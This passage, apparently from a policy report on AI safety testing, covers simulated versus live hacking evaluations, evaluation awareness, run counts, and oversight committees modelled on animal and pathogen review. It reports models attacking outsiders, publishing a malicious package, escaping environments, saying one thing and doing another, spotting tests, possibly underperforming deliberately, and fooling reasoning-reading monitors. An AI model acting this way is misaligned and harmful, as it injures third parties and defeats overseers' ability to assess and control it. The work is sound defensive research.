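The researchers also tried an even safer test, pausing the task to ask the model about the situation. After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when the task resumed. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A questionnaire would therefore have been a poor substitute for the simulated run, even though neither could hurt anyone.

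Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and under 10% for the rest. Astra might have behaved differently with a real connection, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis of the replay. The low figures for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected a test of their alignment, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better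 at spotting the test.

They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Models also say this when it's false, as they did in the incidents, and OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. Bad behaviour in a test therefore seems a good reason to investigate a model, but Astra's 32% is not an estimate of how often it would attack real people.

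### Why a safer test can be less valid

A simulated test is safe because its tools aren't connected to anything real, but a capable model can sometimes detect this. A security certificate might fail to validate, a reply might arrive too quickly, or a message from a supposed colleague might read as if a language model wrote it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers therefore can't rely on the same simulation indefinitely.

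Several measurements suggest that evaluation awareness is growing, though they count different things. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore miss much of the problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's tools for inspecting a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

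UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported the highest figure in December. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, a test with 300 runs would contain only about 12 in which the model didn't raise the possibility. Even if the model didn't misbehave in any of those 12, that would be weak evidence, because a model that misbehaved in 22% of such runs would still show no misbehavior in 12 runs about 5% of the time.

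People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence of this in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. A model took more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, when they removed awareness of the test from its reasoning, and fewer when they added it. Awareness can also distort capability tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model could deliberately score low on dangerous tasks, for instance to improve its chances of release.

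A November 2026 OpenAI study compared how well six models respected warnings on a test and in roughly similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their behavior seemed to depend on what they guessed the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, apparently because they took the warning for a trick.

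A model may act worse in a simulation than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is real, and better if it thinks its conduct is being graded. Both thoughts can occur in one transcript, so testers can't correct a simulated result by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

A live internet connection doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the situation as real. Mythos 5 was on the real internet during the incident in which it published a malicious package. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning described what it saw as simulated in 72% of its actions and clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in about 1%. Testers who accept the hazard of a live connection may therefore still get a model that is as confused about its situation as it would be in a simulation.

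### Older models, stand-ins and partial safeguards

An older model is useful for finding faults in a test, such as an open connection or an impossible task, before a more capable model encounters them, but it's a poor guide to how the newer model will behave. In the institute's 100 challenges, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1.

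Older results may be more useful for predicting skill. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using studies of earlier models to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Testers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run a full study with human participants only as a spot check or when the forecast crosses a set limit. These forecasts are likely to be weakest for models far more capable than any in the earlier data, which are also the models people most want to know about.

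The same paper recommends harmless stand-ins for tasks that would be unethical to run, such as developing a biological weapon. Researchers can't check a stand-in against the dangerous task itself, so they can score tasks on several features to measure how similar they are, then check whether results on the stand-in predict results on other safe tasks that are about as similar to it as the dangerous task is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, that results on the stand-in should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on those other tasks.

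That is a low bar, because a stand-in that explains 25% of the variation reduces the typical prediction error by only about 13% compared with guessing the average every time (the remaining error is √0.75, or about 87%, of the original). This might be enough to decide which tasks deserve a closer look, but it is not enough to declare a model safe.

How much information testers lose by leaving safeguards on depends on which safeguards they choose. Anthropic ran the filters from its public models over the transcripts of its three July incidents. The filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise, before the model had done anything wrong. Each filter also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. A single flag is enough to end a session, so a hacking test with these filters on would measure almost nothing.

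Anthropic's escape monitors caught the harmful behaviour reliably, and testers who keep one on lose only the chance to see what the model would have done after escaping. The monitor should probably not rely on the model's explanations. Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. In that reasoning, the model repeatedly claimed that the targets were simulated.

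Testers can also allow the model to quit. In a replay of the July incident involving Anthropic's research model, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault had made the task impossible. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. Requiring a reason partly addresses the worry that a model allowed to quit will give up on tasks it could have finished.

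Some questions can be split between two safer tests. A sealed network with real software can measure skill, and a simulation with easy break-ins can measure willingness. But a short test of willingness could easily miss behaviour that develops over a long run. For example, when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's transcript with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

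### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.99^n. Reaching a 95% chance takes about ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298, runs. The expected number of accidents is n times the accident rate, so it keeps rising with more runs while the chance of seeing the behavior at least once levels off.

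The table compares two accident rates. The lower one is invented, and the higher one comes from the UK institute's open-internet test, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports this figure.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Expected accidents at 1 in 1,000 | Expected accidents at 9 in 43 |
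|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.03 | 6 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1 | 21 |
| 298 | 95% | 0.3 | 62 |
| 596 | 99.7% | 0.6 | 125 |

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, going from 100 runs to 298 adds 32 percentage points to the chance of seeing it. Doubling the number of runs from there adds fewer than five points and doubles the expected number of accidents. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of runs, 30 runs give a 96% chance of seeing it, so a team should state how rare a behaviour it needs to detect before it asks for hundreds of runs.

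Doing fewer runs doesn't remove the hazard when the behaviour being tested is itself harmful. Suppose testers want to know whether a model attacks outsiders, and it does so in 1% of runs on the open internet. In 298 runs, they would expect about three attacks. If they did the runs one at a time and stopped at the first attack, they would expect just under one attack and do about 95 runs on average. They would learn less about the rate, and the model would probably still attack someone. With a simulation, or a monitor that blocks the attack before it is carried out, they could do all 298 runs.

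A clean result also doesn't rule out much. After 298 runs with no sign of the behaviour, the true rate could easily be 0.5%, which would mean a very large number of incidents in a product that people use millions of times a day. Detecting a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs. Only a test with a very low accident rate can justify that many, so testers sometimes learn more from safer designs because they can run them more often.

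### The same decision

"Tells as much" can simply mean that the safer test would lead to the same decision. The payroll team's plan to stop after a high score on the sealed network is based on this idea.

Whether a less hazardous test tells a developer enough depends on the decision it informs, as OpenAI's study of warnings shows. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it respects at least 80% of warnings, and the model would respect 85% in real use. If the test understates this by 10.2 to 37.4 points, the model will score between 48% and 75%, and the developer will wrongly hold it back. But OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The same test could therefore be good enough for choosing between two models, even if it is useless for applying the 80% rule.

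How often two tests agree is also an imperfect measure, because some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose 20 out of 100 future models would fail an open-internet test. A sealed test fails 17 of those 20, plus five models that would have passed the open-internet test. The two tests agree on 92 models, but three dangerous models are released with weak safeguards. Suppose the developer then sets a stricter limit, so that the sealed test fails all 20 dangerous models and 25 others. Agreement drops to 75% and 25 models get unnecessary safeguards, but no dangerous model is released with weak ones.

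Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, a safer test is as informative as a riskier one if it would rarely clear a model that the riskier test would have caught, and if the developer can accept the extra false alarms.

Nobody can know what the riskier test would have found without running it, but past incidents and ordinary use offer a partial check. In the UK institute's live test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. In the institute's later simulated challenges, they attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% and 7%. The percentages differ widely between the tests, partly because the tasks and the behaviour counted were different, but in both tests Mythos 5's rate was seven to nine times Sol's. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Sol took unauthorised actions in only one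 live run.

The definition also works badly for exploratory tests, which may not be meant to inform any particular decision. The institute hadn't set out to learn whether an agent would invent several people to pressure a maintainer, but found out by testing on the open internet. A simulation could have shown the same thing if somebody had thought to include a code-sharing site with a maintainer who answered messages. In exploratory tests, testers could start with the safest version and say what they would have to see before moving to a more realistic one.

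For tests of skill that inform a release decision, a sealed network or a set of replica services is probably enough in most cases, especially if the developer treats a low score as inconclusive. It is harder to find a safer test that is equally informative about a model's tendencies. Simulations can reveal bad behaviour and allow comparisons between models, but they can't yet show that a model which recognises tests will behave well outside them. Connecting that model to the real internet wouldn't show this either, so this limitation is a poor reason to run a live test. Realism is probably easiest to justify when testing whether a model can deceive people, since programmed replies imitate people crudely. Even then, testers could recruit consenting participants.

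## Would a review committee make good decisions?

A committee that can reject hazardous tests is useful only if it rejects the right ones. No such committee appears to exist for AI safety tests, so most of the evidence comes from committees that review animal and pathogen research. Anthropic's attempt to vet its own training environments is a more recent comparison.

### Two committees, one proposal

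Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, checked whether different committees reach the same decision. They recruited a random sample of 50 US animal research committees. Each committee submitted three animal behaviour proposals it had recently reviewed, and a second committee in the sample reviewed them again. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a proposal, the other usually approved it.

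Committees can make unrelated decisions and still agree most of the time. If two committees each approve 90% of proposals at random, they will agree on 82% of them (both approve 81% and both reject 1%). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If two committees with the same approval rates agreed on 90% of proposals, kappa would be only 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

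US animal research committees approve nearly all proposals. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the committees in the 2001 study had approved 98% of the proposals submitted to them, and had rated them much more favourably than the outside reviewers did. If the 98% covers all 150 proposals, the original committees rejected only about three, which is too few to show whether they rejected the right ones.

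The reviewers judged 61% of the 150 proposals to be hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have come from vague proposals, since two committees may fill in the missing details differently. A standard form with specific questions would help with that, but not with disagreements among members about how much risk is acceptable.

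### Few refusals, more changes

A committee can require changes to a project as well as refuse it. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a study of Swedish animal committees that covered 3,607 meetings between 1989 and 2000. The committees approved the great majority of applications, but approved 18.1% only after changes, most of which were refinements. Some of the projects were up for renewal and had already been through a committee.

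A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a committee makes good decisions. Some critics take it as a sign that committees don't work, while others reply that there is no standard for how many proposals a committee should reject. A committee that approved everything without reading it would have a high approval rate, but so might one that works well, because researchers who expect a review may drop their worst ideas before submitting a plan. To tell the difference, somebody would have to compare the plans researchers first had in mind with the ones they submitted, or give the committee some plans with known faults.

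### Poor searches for alternatives

The record is weakest on whether a safer method would do, which is the question that matters most for hazardous AI tests. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *APHIS Animal Care Program Inspection and Enforcement Activities* (2005), problems with the search for alternatives were the most common violation at US research facilities in fiscal years 2002 to 2004. Inspectors cited 322 facilities for them, or 29% of the average number operating. A 2014 audit by the same office counted 566 violations in the review of proposals at 288 of 1,117 facilities over three years. These included inadequate searches for alternatives, but also incomplete descriptions of how researchers would use the animals.

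The audits show that a legal duty to search for alternatives, with a committee to enforce it, can still leave many facilities without an adequate record of the search. They don't show how many workable alternatives the researchers missed, because an investigator could keep a poor record of a thorough search or a careful record of a search done only as a formality.

Committee members also describe their work differently from how documents record it. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies from several countries. In one survey, members reported that they searched thoroughly for alternatives. But in studies of application forms, written decisions and meeting transcripts, committees discussed replacing animals only sporadically and paid more attention to reducing their suffering (refinement). They also discussed an experiment's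 harms more often than its benefits, and some members had been told not to judge its value to society.

Lack of expertise is one likely reason. *Reviewing the Review* describes a 1998 Swedish government report, which concluded that committees had neither the competence nor the resources to determine themselves whether alternatives existed. They had to rely on what applicants told them. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional animal care and use committees*, similarly criticize the US system, where the law doesn't require members to know the field under review or the methods that might replace animals. They add that most US research institutions now let a single member approve a proposal.

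Committees can also trust applicants too much on scientific quality. *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence* checked 1,277 applications to the Swiss authorities for seven basic precautions against bias, such as randomisation and blinding. It concluded that the authorities were relying on confidence in the researchers.

US laboratory inspectors still think the committees have done some good. The USDA (2000) surveyed its 40 veterinary inspectors, most of whom had started the job by about 1991, when the rules took effect. Of the 32 who answered a question about the rules' overall effect, 19 thought the rules had greatly improved animal welfare, 11 thought they had slightly improved it, and two saw no effect. The inspectors enforced the rules themselves, so they may have been generous. On a five-point scale, they gave committees 4.0 for meeting the membership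 requirements but 2.7 for monitoring whether researchers followed their approved plans.

### What pathogen regulators have stopped

The US Federal Select Agent Program licenses laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it restricts some experiments with them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, found that the programme had prevented about 10 potentially hazardous experiments by late 2021. It had also suspended or revoked about 10 organisations' permission to use the listed agents by 2016, when about 300 were registered. They take this as evidence that the programme has reduced risk, since without it the work would probably have gone ahead.

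The figures don't show whether the 10 experiments would have caused any harm, or whether the programme let more dangerous ones through. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme handles familiar hazards well but uncertain ones badly, because it works from a list of known pathogens and so misses new ones that a laboratory might engineer. They prefer the Canadian system, which also has a list but requires a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work that isn't on it.

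A broad rule also has problems. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, described the scope of the 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogens as broad and subjective. It warned that institutions screening research with unclear criteria may miss risky projects, or cause delays by sending every project to the funding agency. Staffing for this work ranges from one person at some institutions to whole departments at others.

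An AI committee would need both kinds of rule. A list that included "live internet connection" would have covered the UK institute's test, but not a test in which thousands of agents shared an internal package server, unless someone had already added shared servers.

### Anthropic's review of its training environments

AI developers already review some things in large numbers, including training environments. A training environment is a task or set of tasks with a reward for success, and a faulty one can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic had automated checks to flag suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

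In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. It reinstated these environments only after fixing them. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

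When faults are uncommon, most of a monitor's warnings can be false. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of flawed environments and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, it will produce 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. If only 10 are flawed, it will produce nine correct warnings and 99 false ones, and a busy reviewer will soon expect the next warning to be false. A design committee would face the same problem if most of the tests it saw were harmless.

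These reviewers' mistakes are a reason to keep the number of cases small, whoever decides them. They don't support choosing internal review over a committee, because the reviewers worked for Anthropic. Reviewers also can't catch problems in work that nobody sends them. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in the same month as the freeze, and it acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments, where the July incidents happened.

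### Would review on paper have prevented the 2026 incidents?

No investigator has published an answer to this question. The analysis in the table is based on the organisations' own accounts and assumes a committee that read a written plan but did not inspect any machines.

| Choice or fault | What the committee would have read | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **UK institute:** open internet without live monitoring | An accurate description of both choices | Probably, if members were willing to question common practice |
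| **UK institute:** an error in some runs' instructions | Probably the intended instructions | Unlikely, unless somebody tried the task |
| **Anthropic:** live connection by mistake | "No internet access" | No |
| **Anthropic:** no limits on where to look for the flag | The prompt, with no such limits | Possibly |
| **Anthropic:** a fictional company with a real website's name | The name, if the task files came with the plan | Possibly, if somebody looked it up |
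| **OpenAI:** unknown flaw in the package server | A server that only fetched software | No |
| **OpenAI:** restart with the same basic layout | The plan, plus whatever staff reported about the earlier misuse | Probably, if the reports were complete |

The UK institute's test is the strongest case for a committee because the internet connection was deliberate. But open internet access was common practice, so committee members from the same field might not have questioned it. Animal committees mostly ask for refinements, so a committee might well have kept the connection and asked for a live monitor. A monitor could still have prevented much of the harm, since the agents' actions were spread over four days and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert.

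In Anthropic's case, the belief that the network was sealed would have made other parts of the plan look acceptable too. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new programmers, which told them to install a software package that didn't exist on the real public registry. The instructions would have been harmless on a sealed network, but because the network was connected to the internet, they gave the model a reason to publish a malicious package under that name. Reviewers would have found this hazard by checking the connection, but not by reading the plan.

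A committee would have had little chance of spotting the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server, but by the July restart it could have asked OpenAI to load packages onto the machines in advance. However, OpenAI's own leaders didn't have all the facts at that point, and an outside committee would probably have known even less unless staff were required to send it every alert from a test it had approved.

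A committee would therefore have had its best chance with choices that people made knowingly, and would have needed technical checks to deal with the rest. Its supporters might hope for a broader role, but this one includes two of the most important decisions in the three sets of incidents, the UK institute's open connection and OpenAI's restart.

### Which tests the committee should see

The simplest objection to a committee is that it would have too much to review. *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* covers several South Korean institutions, most of which review 200 to 300 new animal proposals a year with about 10 reviewers. Seoul National University reviews about 1,000, with 15 members and nine additional reviewers. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for a single model, so a committee that reviewed each benchmark separately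 would spend a typical year's capacity on one release.

Most of those benchmarks can't hurt anyone, so they would not meet any of the triggers for full review (a live connection, a shared server or a model that has already escaped). To cover other hazards, any employee or committee member could refer a test to the committee.

The people who designed the test should not decide whether it meets a trigger. In pathogen research, the Institute for Progress' *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023) recommends giving that job to institutions instead of lead investigators, because laboratories often don't follow the method they proposed for identifying risky work. It also recommends spot audits, with anonymised findings that other institutions can learn from. A developer could have its security staff apply the triggers, and the committee could check a random sample of the tests they let through.

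Approving whole classes of test would reduce the workload further. COGR's *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* suggests letting researchers choose from "procedure libraries", with standard text and pre-approved drug doses, and having staff handle small changes. An AI library might contain a sealed network with a fixed monitor, a set of replica internet services, and a standard prompt that lists the permitted targets. Testers could combine these without seeking approval again.

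An approval could remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed, as the UK institute's earlier judgement about internet access did. Each approval should therefore name the strongest model it covers. If a new model scored higher than that one on a sealed hacking benchmark, the approval would lapse until somebody renewed it. It would also lapse if any model escaped from the approved environment.

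### Who should sit on it

Hansen and colleagues found that animal researchers made up an average of 67% of committee members at 21 leading US research institutions and chaired 93% of committees. People with no connection to the institution made up 10% of members. The team argues that members may not want to criticise colleagues who will later review their own proposals, especially when they vote openly. Some of the team worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, but they took the membership figures from official records. The team did not test whether committees with more outsiders make different decisions.

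Some other countries require more outsiders. Laypeople and animal welfare experts from outside the institution must make up half of each committee in Sweden and a third in Australia. In *Animal Research, Accountability, Openness and Public Engagement*, a forum of experts from several countries favoured having more community members on committees and making review independent of the institution doing the research.

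Independent reviewers would be hard to find because few people know how to test advanced AI models, and many of them work for a developer, used to, or depend on one for contracts and access. An outside testing firm may worry that it will lose its next contract if it rejects a developer's design. A government institute could reduce that pressure by appointing and paying the committee's members, but someone else would have to review the institute's own tests. Paying members would also help with recruitment, since MITRE warns that a heavier workload makes volunteers harder to find.

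A committee of seven might have two of the developer's employees from outside the test team, two independent security engineers, a measurement specialist, somebody from a government institute, and somebody who could speak for the people at risk, such as a maintainer of open-source software. Most members would come from outside the company. The security engineers would judge whether a replica service is practical, so the committee wouldn't have to rely on the test team's word. The measurement specialist could judge whether 200 runs would do instead of 2,000.

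Governments have had trouble hiring AI experts, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out, but a committee that reviews 20 or 30 tests a year doesn't need many. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also found that well-trained federal inspectors in the pathogen programme mostly had adequate expertise, although they needed continuing training and could benefit from outside advice.

### Checking the committee's judgement

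The 2001 study suggests an easy way to check whether an AI committee is consistent. The committee could send one design in ten to a second panel, without revealing the first decision, and publish the kappa each year. Members could also write down their votes before they meet, which would show how often discussion changes votes and make it harder for one confident member to decide for everyone.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so the committee should also receive some designs with known faults. One could be a disguised version of the UK institute's July test. With 20 faulty designs, a committee that catches 90% of faults would catch at least 16 about 96% of the time, while a committee that catches half would do so less than 1% of the time. The committee would also need to receive sound designs, since it could catch every faulty one by rejecting everything.

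This kind of checking is probably more valuable than any particular membership rule. If the committee did no better than chance, the developer could replace it or narrow its job.

### Secrecy, deadlines and appeals

Developers will worry about showing outsiders the details of a dangerous test, but the committee rarely needs the most sensitive ones. To judge whether a hacking test needs internet access, it has to know the network layout, the permissions, the limits in the prompt and the number of runs, but not the working attack code. If the danger depends on a secret, two members with security clearance could read the full plan on the developer's premises and report to the others. The public could get yearly totals of approvals, changes, refusals and days taken.

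The burden of delay is harder to judge. The National Research Council's *Strategies That Influence Cost Containment in Animal Research Facilities* (2000) notes that universities had complained for years about the money and time that animal research rules require, but that the cost of compliance was difficult to estimate. MITRE predicts that a clear, well-designed policy for pathogen research would slow some work without causing major delays. An AI committee should record its own delays from the first day.

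A fixed deadline of, say, five working days would limit delays, but it is harder to decide what should happen when the committee misses it. If the test could then go ahead, a developer could avoid review by submitting more plans in one week than the committee could handle. If the test had to wait, a slow committee could block urgent work without giving a reason. A compromise is to let the team start with the safest version in the library, such as the sealed network, while the committee decides on the riskier one.

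Emergencies need a separate rule. For pathogens, the Institute for Progress supports an exemption for developing countermeasures to a disease that is already spreading. The exemption would end when the declared public health emergency ended. An AI developer might likewise need to reproduce an attack that its released model is already carrying out. Two committee members could approve this within hours, for a fixed number of runs with a live monitor, and the full committee could review the decision afterwards.

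A team that thinks the committee has made a mistake should be able to appeal, but not to the executives who want to release the model. A second panel could hear the case once, after reading the first panel's written reasons. Because panels may judge the same design differently, unlimited appeals would let a team keep trying until one approved it. If each panel has an independent 50% chance of passing a needlessly hazardous design, a team that can try three panels has an 87.5% chance of getting it through. For the same reason, a developer should have to disclose earlier refusals when it takes a design to another committee or testing firm.

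### Making sure the approved test is the one that runs

Researchers may not follow a plan after a committee approves it. A committee in California approved the use of about 80 rabbits to produce antibodies, but the researchers used 1,024. In North Carolina, a committee approved inducing diabetes in 10 rabbits, but the researcher used 46, and 21 of them died. In its 2014 audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that inspectors had cited 46 facilities for departing from approved plans over three years. That is probably an undercount, because inspectors generally visit once a year and may not see an experiment in progress. Of the 29 facilities that the auditors visited, 19 had a programme for monitoring research after approval.

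AI developers could do much better than this, since a startup check like those for sealed plans can enforce many of the terms. If the approved settings included the number of runs, say 200, the test system would also block the 201st, and testers who needed more would have to ask for approval.

Some terms can't be written into a configuration file. Software can count runs, but it can't easily check whether the person watching the monitor is paying attention or whether a task's instructions still make sense after an edit. Somebody outside the test team should check these occasionally, without warning. The committee should also receive every serious alert and have the power to suspend its approval. If OpenAI's benchmark had been subject to that rule, the June alert would have reached people who weren't responsible for keeping the benchmark running.

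### When refusal leaves a model untested

A refusal can be dangerous too. If a committee blocks a hacking test and the developer releases the model anyway, the public may face an ability that nobody has measured. The committee may lean towards refusing, because people would blame it for an accident during a test it approved, but probably not for harm from a model whose test it blocked. The animal committees' approval rates suggest the opposite tendency, but most of their members came from the institutions that wanted the research done.

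To guard against this, a committee that refuses a design should have to name one it would accept. For the payroll test, it might refuse access to the open internet but approve the replica services. If it can't name one, it should have to explain why no version of the test is worth the risk.

The developer should then assume the model has the ability it couldn't test. A model that might be able to break into company networks would get the same safeguards as one that can. This would also stop a developer from using a refusal to avoid a worrying result. If the model was harmless, the developer would lose some sales or make the model less useful than it could be, which gives it a reason to design a safer test and try again.

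That rule works less well for tendencies. A developer can add hacking filters in case a model is a skilled hacker, but no single safeguard covers every way a model might misbehave. The closest equivalent is to restrict what the model can do without supervision, for instance by withholding access to the internet or to other people's accounts until a safer test gives some evidence about its behaviour. A developer might refuse such restrictions on a commercial product, and unless a law or contract bound it to the committee's decision, it could release the model untested and unrestricted.
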